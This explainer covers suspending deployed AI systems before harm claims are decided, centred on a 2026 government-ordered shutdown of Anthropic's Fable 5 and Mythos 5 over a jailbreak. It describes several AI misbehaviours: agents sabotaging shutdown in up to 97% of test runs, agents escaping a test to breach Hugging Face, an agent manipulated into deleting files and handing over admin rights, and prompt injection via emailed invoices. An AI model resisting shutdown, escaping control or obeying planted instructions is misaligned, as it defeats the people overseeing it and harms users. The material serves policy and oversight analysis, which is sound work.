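# Suspending Deployed AI Systems Before Harm Claims Are Decided

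## What it means to suspend an AI system before a claim is decided

A provisional suspension is a temporary stop or restriction of an AI system already in use, imposed after a credible report of harm but before a court, regulator or other reviewer has decided whether the report is right. Lawyers call that decision adjudication. A later review lifts, narrows or confirms the suspension. The report can come from anyone, including a user, a security researcher, a competitor, a government agency or the developer's own monitoring staff.

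Regulators suspended aircraft in this way before they suspended AI systems. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March, within days of the aircraft's second fatal crash and before investigators had found a cause. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before it flew again. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts machines that are already running, calls the order a pure example of an emergency halt and finds nothing in AI governance to match the orderly return to service. A prominent AI case followed in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US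 'national security' order* (2026).

### What a provisional suspension is not

A developer that refuses to release an AI system withholds a product the public has never had. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Suspending a deployed system is harder to justify, mostly because it takes away something that people may have built their working day around.

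A permanent ban, unlike a suspension, is meant to be final. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent, and a deleted model cannot be restored after a review. The distinction is less clear in practice. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began posting racist messages, and the shutdown became permanent. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) classes the shutdown as a reform, a sign that the company no longer accepted such a system. A suspension with no review date and no conditions for return can become a ban without anyone deciding to impose one.

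A product recall follows a finding that the product is defective and aims to repair it, which doesn't always require taking it out of use. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their automatic steering, the company sent out a software update and the cars stayed on the road.

Removing a single output does not suspend the system that produced it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, a sexual image published without the consent of the person shown. Like a suspension, the removal comes before any court has ruled. But if an AI system generated the image, that system remains available to its users.

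### What can be stopped, and who can stop it

A developer can switch off a whole model, the trained system that many products may share, or only a feature, such as web browsing or payments. It can also switch off one user's agent, an AI system that takes actions for that person through tools and accounts. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for developers whose models turn out to be dangerous after release, includes blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, forbidding certain uses, and pulling the model from the market altogether. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar range of measures for hosted services, from slowing access to suspending one customer, retiring one version, or closing the whole platform, and finds four vendors that offer some of them. These measures all require the company to still hold the model. Once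 people have downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters its maker has published, the maker cannot switch off their copies.

Developers, the platforms that host or distribute a system, regulators and courts can all bring about a stop. Perez gives some idea of how often each does. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, and had two language models from rival companies classify each one independently, settling their disagreements by rules that he had fixed beforehand. After he set aside the cases in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them nothing stopped the system. In the other 241:

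| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The developer or operator withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system fired | 32 |

Perez's low total may be an undercount. It excludes withdrawals made after the harm was over, and stops that quietly prevented harm are less likely to reach a public database. Even so, in the cases counted, companies stopped their own systems more often than agencies stopped them, and courts stopped them least often. A body with the power to order a stop usually can't carry it out itself. A regulator can order a model offline, for example, but the company that runs the servers has to do it.

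### Five steps from report to review

A suspension starts with a **report**, in which someone claims that a system is causing harm or is about to. Someone then does a quick **check** of whether the claim is credible, which may include trying to reproduce the fault, looking at logs and finding out who is complaining. The check is much less thorough than an investigation.

Then someone with authority makes a **decision** on whether to stop anything, and how much. Ireland's *Digital Services Act 2024*, which concerns online platforms and not AI as such, allows the regulator to order interim measures if there is prima facie evidence of a continuing breach (evidence strong enough to stand unless someone rebuts it), if serious harm could occur before a final decision, and if the platform could do something to avoid or reduce that harm. Other rules first give the company a chance to fix the problem.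 Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a national authority takes "provisional measures" against a system once its operator has failed to correct the problem within a set period.

Stopping the system includes telling users and moving those who cannot do without the service to a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues would have companies do much of this work before any report arrives, because a company that has not decided who may withdraw a model, or what a hospital should use in its place, will be slow to act or will cause harm when it does.

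The **review** comes last and determines whether the stop should continue. Its criteria may differ from those used in adjudication. To return the 737 MAX to service, the FAA required proof that operators had removed the risk, not a completed accident investigation. Reviewers could likewise lift an AI system's suspension because the developer has fixed the fault, even if a dispute over who caused the original harm continues for years.

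One report of harm can lead to suspensions of very different scope. Suppose a company sells an office assistant built on its own model. The assistant reads email and drafts replies, and it also pays invoices for customers who turn that option on. A bookkeeper reports that her assistant paid £6,000 overnight to a supplier she has never heard of. She suspects that it followed an instruction someone had hidden in an emailed invoice.

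The company could suspend her agent alone by withdrawing its access to her bank and mailbox until a person has read the logs. Only her office would then have to pay bills by hand. That is enough if the trouble lies in her own settings, for example if she allowed payments to new suppliers without approval. If the payment tool accepts account numbers from any email, every customer who uses it is at risk, and the company has reason to switch off the payment feature for all of them while leaving the email functions running. If the model follows hidden instructions in almost any text it reads, other businesses' agents on the same model are vulnerable too, and some have access to far more than an invoice account. The company might then withdraw the model from everyone, including people who only use it to translate letters.

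At nine in the morning, the company has only one email and does not know which of these it is facing. Another possibility is that a colleague of the bookkeeper approved the payment and forgot to mention it.

### Two ways to be wrong

If the colleague did approve the payment, withdrawing the model would be a **mistaken suspension**, meaning a system is stopped because of a report that turns out to be wrong or trivial. If the payment tool is faulty and the company does nothing, or shuts off only the one agent, the result is a **missed harm**, meaning a system is left running despite a report that turns out to be right. Statisticians call these errors false positives (Type I) and false negatives (Type II).

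Perez describes how Washington's transit authority moved from one error towards the other in handling the emergency stop buttons on its escalators. It first kept quiet about the buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. After an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs. Making the buttons conspicuous makes rescue more likely, but it also makes pranks easier.

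The same thing happens with any rule that acts on uncertain reports. Imagine that a company receives 1,000 harm reports, of which 100 are right, and that its check gives each report a score for credibility. Right reports tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The company has to choose the score at which it will act. With made-up but plausible figures, the results might look like this:

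| Rule | Right reports acted on | Missed harms | Mistaken suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a low score | 90 of 100 | 10 | 300 of 900 |
| Stop only on a high score | 60 of 100 | 40 | 60 of 900 |
| Better check, well-chosen score | 90 of 100 | 10 | 60 of 900 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Both fall together only when the check gets better at separating right reports from wrong ones. The low-score rule catches most real harms, but 300 of its 390 stops are mistakes because most of the reports were wrong.

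Better checks take resources. The same problem arises in clinical trials, where Grieve (2024) observes in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* that researchers with limited resources have to trade one type of error against the other. For a suspension, the scarce resource is often time. Another day of checking may well reduce mistakes, but if the report is right, it also allows another day of harm.

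A better rule can make more mistakes in total, because the two errors are seldom equally harmful. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) works through a trial of a new treatment under the conventional error rates. There is a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the treatment, which shortens patients' lives by two-thirds of a year on average, and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, which shortens them by four years. The expected losses are 1/30 and 4/5 of a year. Swapping the two error rates changes these to 2/15 and 1/5, so the larger loss falls by three-quarters. For suspension, this supports a low threshold where a missed harm would be grave and a stop would do little damage, and a high one where many people depend on the system and the alleged harm is small.

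Mistaken suspensions can also cause missed harms later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites a study of an aircraft system that automatically pulls the plane up when it is about to hit the ground. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection when they needed it. That is one pilot's opinion, but a company that has lost a week of business to a false report might well react the same way.

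### The case for stopping first, and the case against

People who favor stopping a system first point to the harm that continues while others gather facts. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, which had escaped from a test. Waiting for that answer would have given the agents four more days. Hugging Face was defending its own machines, which is easier to justify than switching off someone else's product. But Perez's figures suggest that hesitation is common elsewhere. He judged that someone could have stopped the system in 340 of the 972 incidents in which no one did.

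Opponents' first objection is that false reports could trigger a suspension. If anyone can trigger one, people could do so to hurt a rival or silence a critic, or because they are confused. One British rail operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, even though pulling the alarm without cause is an offence. AI agents can also be tricked into shutting themselves down. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

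Suspending a system also cuts off the service it provides. O'Brien and colleagues, who want developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, concede that a shutdown can break applications customers have built on it, and that people in some industries could die as a result. They also worry that a company that readily shuts down its models will fall behind competitors that do not.

A separate objection is that suspending a system without a hearing would be wrong even if every suspension turned out to be correct. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, criticizes the US government for presenting its evidence verbally in June 2026 and never publishing the standard it was applying. She wants written notice, a chance to respond and repair, fixed timelines and a right of appeal, with narrower remedies before a total shutdown. She makes an exception for a credible risk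 of catastrophe. Nearly everyone in both camps accepts that some systems should be stopped before a ruling and that not every complaint should stop one. They disagree about how often reports are right, how fast the harm grows, whether a narrower remedy would be enough, and whether a prompt review actually follows.

### Where the evidence comes from

AI incident records cannot yet settle those points. Perez recorded what stopped each system, but not whether the claim behind the stop proved correct. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used 9,705 entries from three incident databases to classify how organisations respond. They warn that a report of a restriction does not prove that anyone carried it out or that it worked. Two older practices have longer records.

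Copyright takedown is one example of acting on a claim before it is decided. Since 1998, under section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, online services have removed material when a copyright owner sends a notice, and have considered objections afterwards. Researchers have archives of these notices, so they can study how people use an easy-to-use power to remove other people's work, including how often the notices are faulty, who abuses them, and whether the people affected object. The archives are a poor guide to the benefits of stopping an AI system, because leaving a song online for another week does much less harm than letting an agent keep emptying bank accounts. They are also a poor guide to the harm that stopping a system can do, because taking down one file does not cut off a service that a hospital relies on.

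The other is incident response, the organised practice of detecting, containing and learning from failures in running systems. Engineers in this field routinely switch things off before they know the cause, and their experience can show how quick, narrow and reversible a stop can be. It is less useful for dealing with false accusations, because the team that shuts a system down usually runs it, can read its logs and bears the losses from the outage, so it has little reason to invent a complaint against itself.

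## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off two of them after a warning from one of the company's largest investors. Anthropic had released both on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

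The public version needed safeguards because, according to Anthropic, the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak, a technique for getting past those safeguards, might give anyone a powerful hacking tool. Anthropic and the government still disagree about whether the jailbreak that prompted the order did so.

### From the first warning to the shutdown

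The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 and got it to reveal software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have withheld. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

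*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) includes a different account from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's public statement is consistent with either account. Its spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and declined to share details.

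At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Axios does not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether they had tested the model themselves or whether any competed with Anthropic.

By Friday morning the matter had reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who met Bessent, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others to discuss a response. Officials say they spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person close to the company told Politico that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon and were talking to him within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national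 security threat. Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow.

The models were still online when the 90 minutes ended. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to both models, roughly a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

### Why an order about foreigners switched off everyone

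Lutnick told Anthropic to get a Commerce Department licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explicitly tell the company to shut the models down. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered a French customer in Paris, a French engineer in Chicago on a work visa, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

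According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a bank card don't show citizenship. Anthropic therefore cut off access for all users, including Americans.

One official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

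The order may have been broader than necessary for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted. Two weeks later, officials got around the nationality problem by listing the organisations whose staff, including foreigners, could use that model. They might have resisted such a list on 12 June because they had recently clashed with Anthropic over who was on the company's own list. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111, and that officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms firm, of ties to China. A list would not have helped with Fable 5, which by Anthropic's count had been released to hundreds of millions of people.

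Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Lutnick used an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter telling one company that it now needs a licence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. He also relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 statute, which the department had never used before, according to an export expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order is open to challenge because customers receive Fable 5's answers but never the model itself, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a process called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak, because the same rules exclude compiled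 software, which a determined engineer can also take apart.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane.

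### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who once worked on security at Microsoft and has held two government advisory roles. In her reading, described in *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers had given Fable 5 software with known flaws, and the model refused to search it for security problems but agreed to a more ordinary request to repair it. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use the same information. Moussouris thought that defenders need exactly this help from AI and that the government had overreacted. She also said that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful for defense. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had picked her, and the administration viewed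 her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), so her verdict did little to persuade the people who had issued the order.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The complaint was about the government's case, since Anthropic had already read the report it believed was behind the order. It called the flaws minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. After more than two weeks of testing, it reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. Every other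 model Anthropic tried could write that code too, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 took little away from an attacker who had read Amazon's report. However, they are a company's tests of its own product, and they used easy flaws that both strong and weak models can find. Even better testing of the same examples would not show whether the technique could have got more out of Fable 5 on harder software. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and Kahn reads Moussouris's description the same way.

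Officials described their own evidence to reporters only in outline. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and felt they had "proof". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, argued on X that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

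On this central point, the two sides mostly addressed different questions. Officials worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic focused its defense on what this particular bypass had obtained from the model. A small gap in the safeguards of a very dangerous system can reasonably alarm someone who doesn't yet know how much it exposes. That is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to pause the system for a few days in the meantime. It is a weaker reason to keep the system off once the tests show that the gap exposes little of concern.

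### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" issued the order after he declined. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was "we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". In the same article, a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic says the government tested Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release. An administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

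Both sides' accounts of Friday afternoon could be true. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to produce a repair that the government accepted, so it could not have fixed the problem in 90 minutes, but it could have paused the model and did not. Another source told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". A voluntary pause might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for some customers and choose when to bring it back. It would also have meant withdrawing a product on a deadline, over a complaint the company considered trivial, without knowing what the government believed it had found. Anthropic feared that any developer would then have to do the same whenever someone found a narrow bypass, and it doubts that anyone can build a model without such bypasses.

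### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 had been out for three days, and Anthropic's other models kept running, so few customers can have come to depend on it completely. But Legion said it had a contractual right to Fable 5, "which was integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and Legion's complaint called the harm existential.

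Security teams lost more than most users. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses before attackers caught up. More than a hundred executives and specialists, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", since attackers could use others that were nearly as good. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model. These accounts all come from people who wanted the models restored, and none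 of them estimated the size of the loss.

The damage to trust may last longer. French and British politicians treated the shutdown as proof that their countries could not rely on American AI. Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, advised companies to plan for losing a model without warning, for example by keeping a second one ready. In Washington, a lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer its models for government testing if a result it considered wrong could lead to such an order. Ten days before the suspension order, Trump had signed an executive order that set up such testing as a voluntary scheme. The scheme may no longer be entirely voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the department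 had tools to use if they stayed out of it, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. A US official told Axios that the company believed it had already dealt with the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, said the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic resumed work on them.

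Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than a hundred US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back online on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after it went offline. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for some partners, many of them abroad.

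The main technical change was a new safety classifier. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't measure resistance to other jailbreaks. Fable 5 now notifies users when a request is blocked and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could fix the weakness, but right that a fix would have drawbacks for defenders. If Anthropic is correct that the technique produced only routine defensive work, its customers now put up with more false alarms for very little added safety.

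The government also won commitments less related to this jailbreak. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. According to the summary in Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter of 30 June based the lifting of the controls on three of the company's undertakings: to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these undertakings or if circumstances changed.

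### The case at each of the five steps

Anthropic says Amazon's report was sincere and accurate but misleading about how much harm to expect. The report was good by most standards. Skilled testers documented what they had done, and Amazon had little reason to invent a fault because it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered.

The government's check is harder to judge, because nobody outside the government knows how much of it came before the order. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that CAISI, not his own bureau, was responsible for the testing. If officials did more than run Amazon's findings past the NSA, they did it in less than a day. The most useful comparison would have been with other models. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in a letter,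 *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had made that comparison. They also asked for evidence of a military-intelligence risk, the reason Lutnick had given in his order.

A handful of people made the decision, in an unpublished letter. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, and Kessler said this kind of notice did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process. Even *The Once and Future Fable 3*, an essay that insists there was no jailbreak, holds that the White House needs the power to demand that a model like Fable be taken offline.

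Anthropic controlled every running copy that its customers used and disabled both models in under five hours. It could not limit the suspension to fewer users in that time because neither the order nor its own systems gave it a way to separate the users officials feared from everyone else.

A review followed fairly quickly, but nobody had said in advance what Anthropic had to do to pass it. On 12 June an official told Axios that the models would stay locked until the government had hardened its own defenses (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The next day Sacks said that fixing the jailbreak would be enough. According to press accounts that week, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. The people who had imposed the restriction also decided when to lift it, and they judged Anthropic's repairs and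 promises without ruling on whether the original alarm had been justified.

The jailbreak may not have been the whole reason for the suspension. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If so, the company had no chance to address the suspicion in those talks. The NSA had reportedly wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though Sacks denied any connection.

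## Technical ways to stop a model, a feature or an agent

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone because it had no way to withdraw it from foreigners alone. Any company that receives a harm report is likewise limited to the controls it has already built, most of which are in the software around the model.

### The layers of a hosted AI service

A hosted model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are only a file until a serving system loads them onto chips and feeds them users' requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults that degraded its models in 2025, describes some of the machinery this takes. The company splits each model across tens of chips because it is too big for one. It uses three kinds of hardware and sells its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as directly.

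Safety classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs. The product that people use adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message, and features such as web browsing. User accounts determine who has access. An agent also has tools that connect it to a mailbox, a database or a bank.

| Layer | What an operator can switch off | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
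| Weights | The developer's own copy | Copies that other people hold |
| Serving system | One version of the model, or all of them | Programs that call the model, and actions already under way |
| Safety classifiers | One kind of request or answer | Anything the classifier fails to recognise |
| Product features | Browsing, payments, memory | The model, and other companies' products built on it |
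| User accounts | A person, a customer or a region | Everyone else, and the same person under another account |
| Tools | One connection, such as a bank account | The agent, which may have another route |

Finding the faulty layer can take longer than switching it off. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three unrelated product changes that affected different users at different times. The model's weights were not at fault, so going back to an older model would not have solved the problem.

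### From a tighter classifier to a full shutdown

The narrowest measure is to make a safety classifier stricter. A developer can lower the score at which it blocks a request, which only means changing a setting. It can also retrain the classifier to recognise a new trick, which takes examples and time for testing, as it did with Fable 5. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past this margin reaches harmless material first and has to go much further to reach anything dangerous. Stricter classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic tells customers that its Fable models are not recommended for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifiers catch a large fraction of the questions that such work involves, so for a drug company this measure comes close to withdrawing the product.

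Sending blocked requests to a weaker model disrupts users less than refusing them. When the biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology. The switch happens within the conversation, but only if the developer already has the second model running with spare capacity. It prevents only the additional harm that the stronger model could do. Users get worse answers, and a business that tested its software with one model has some of its requests answered by another.

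If the fault lies in a feature or a tool, the developer can switch it off and leave the rest of the product running. This is fast unless engineers didn't build in a switch and have to rewrite the product first. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which Perez examines, requires teams to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach everyone. O'Brien and colleagues list similar but smaller restrictions, such as shortening the text a model can take in at once, ending long sessions, or preventing customers from retraining the model. Disabling a feature does little when the danger is in what the model knows. For example, turning off web browsing doesn't stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen if it already knows how.

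Rate limits cap how much each customer can use the model in an hour. To apply them, the developer needs to track each account's usage and, ideally, have a list of customers to exempt. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country, and the developer lowers the hourly limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. Limits work against harms that depend on volume, such as spam and mass searches for vulnerable computers, but not against harms that take only a single answer. They also affect the heaviest users first, most of whom may be doing nothing wrong, and someone can get around them by using many accounts.

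A developer can also restrict the model to vetted users, though this is quick only if it has already vetted them. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 this way, and OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. The restriction shuts out legitimate users who never applied, and it depends on attackers not taking over vetted accounts. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a developer decides against keeping trusted customers online during an attack because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

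A provider can block a country using location data, usually from network addresses, which most online services already collect. The block can start almost immediately and suits a regulator whose powers end at its border. But users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and location data doesn't show nationality. A country block would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June 2026. It also cuts off every harmless user in the country, including any hospital that relies on the service.

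Rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. It began the rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. Rollback requires the developer to have kept a working older version without the same defect, and users lose any improvements in the new version. O'Brien and colleagues would also withdraw earlier versions if nobody can tell whether they are safe.

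A full shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines, or destroying the weights. Only the first suits a provisional suspension, because destroyed weights can't be restored after a review and, as Perez points out, cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require companies to preserve the weights and usage records during a stop. A shutdown does the most damage to customers, but the developer can do it without knowing what is causing the harm. Every narrower measure requires some idea of which users, requests or features are responsible, and in the first hours the developer may have none.

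### Why an agent can outlast its stop button

The model inside an agent only writes requests, such as a request to pay an invoice. A separate program carries them out using passwords and digital keys. Perez argues that this makes agents easier to control than they seem, because a company can revoke a key or close an account whatever the model writes. Telling the model to stop is much less reliable. In experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Putting that instruction in the system prompt made most models more likely to resist. The test situations were contrived, and the rate was about 16% in a more realistic benchmark, but that is still far too high a failure rate for a safety measure.

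Because the model and the program are separate, stopping one leaves the other running. Suppose the company behind the bookkeeper's office assistant withdraws its model. Her agent can't make new decisions, but a payment it has already submitted will go through. If the company shuts down the program instead, the model remains available to every other agent, and someone can restart the program on another machine. If the company disconnects the payment tool, the program might pay with a card number saved in the browser.

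The most obvious way to stop an agent is to end its session. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents. Khan replaced the model with scripted steps so that any failure had to come from the framework. None of the six reliably stopped everything. Five can pause an action until a person approves it, but when the agent had another action under way at the same time, all five let that one go ahead. In some frameworks, actions also took effect after the user cancelled the task or the software reported a timeout.

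Khan then connected real models to unmodified frameworks, and an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem did not appear in a standard set of customer-service tasks, because the models there made their changes one at a time. But hidden instructions in text the agent reads could trigger it every time. A company's pause button might therefore work for months and then fail during an attack. Khan's remedy is to route actions through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the failures Khan measured and added about a millisecond to each change, but it cannot block an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

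### Revoking an agent's authority

Ending the session doesn't cancel actions the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has queued a job and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's key and sees the program exit. Even though all three steps succeed, the queued job can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Timers, recurring jobs and keys that the agent has passed to other agents cause the same problem, so an operator needs an inventory of them before anything goes wrong.

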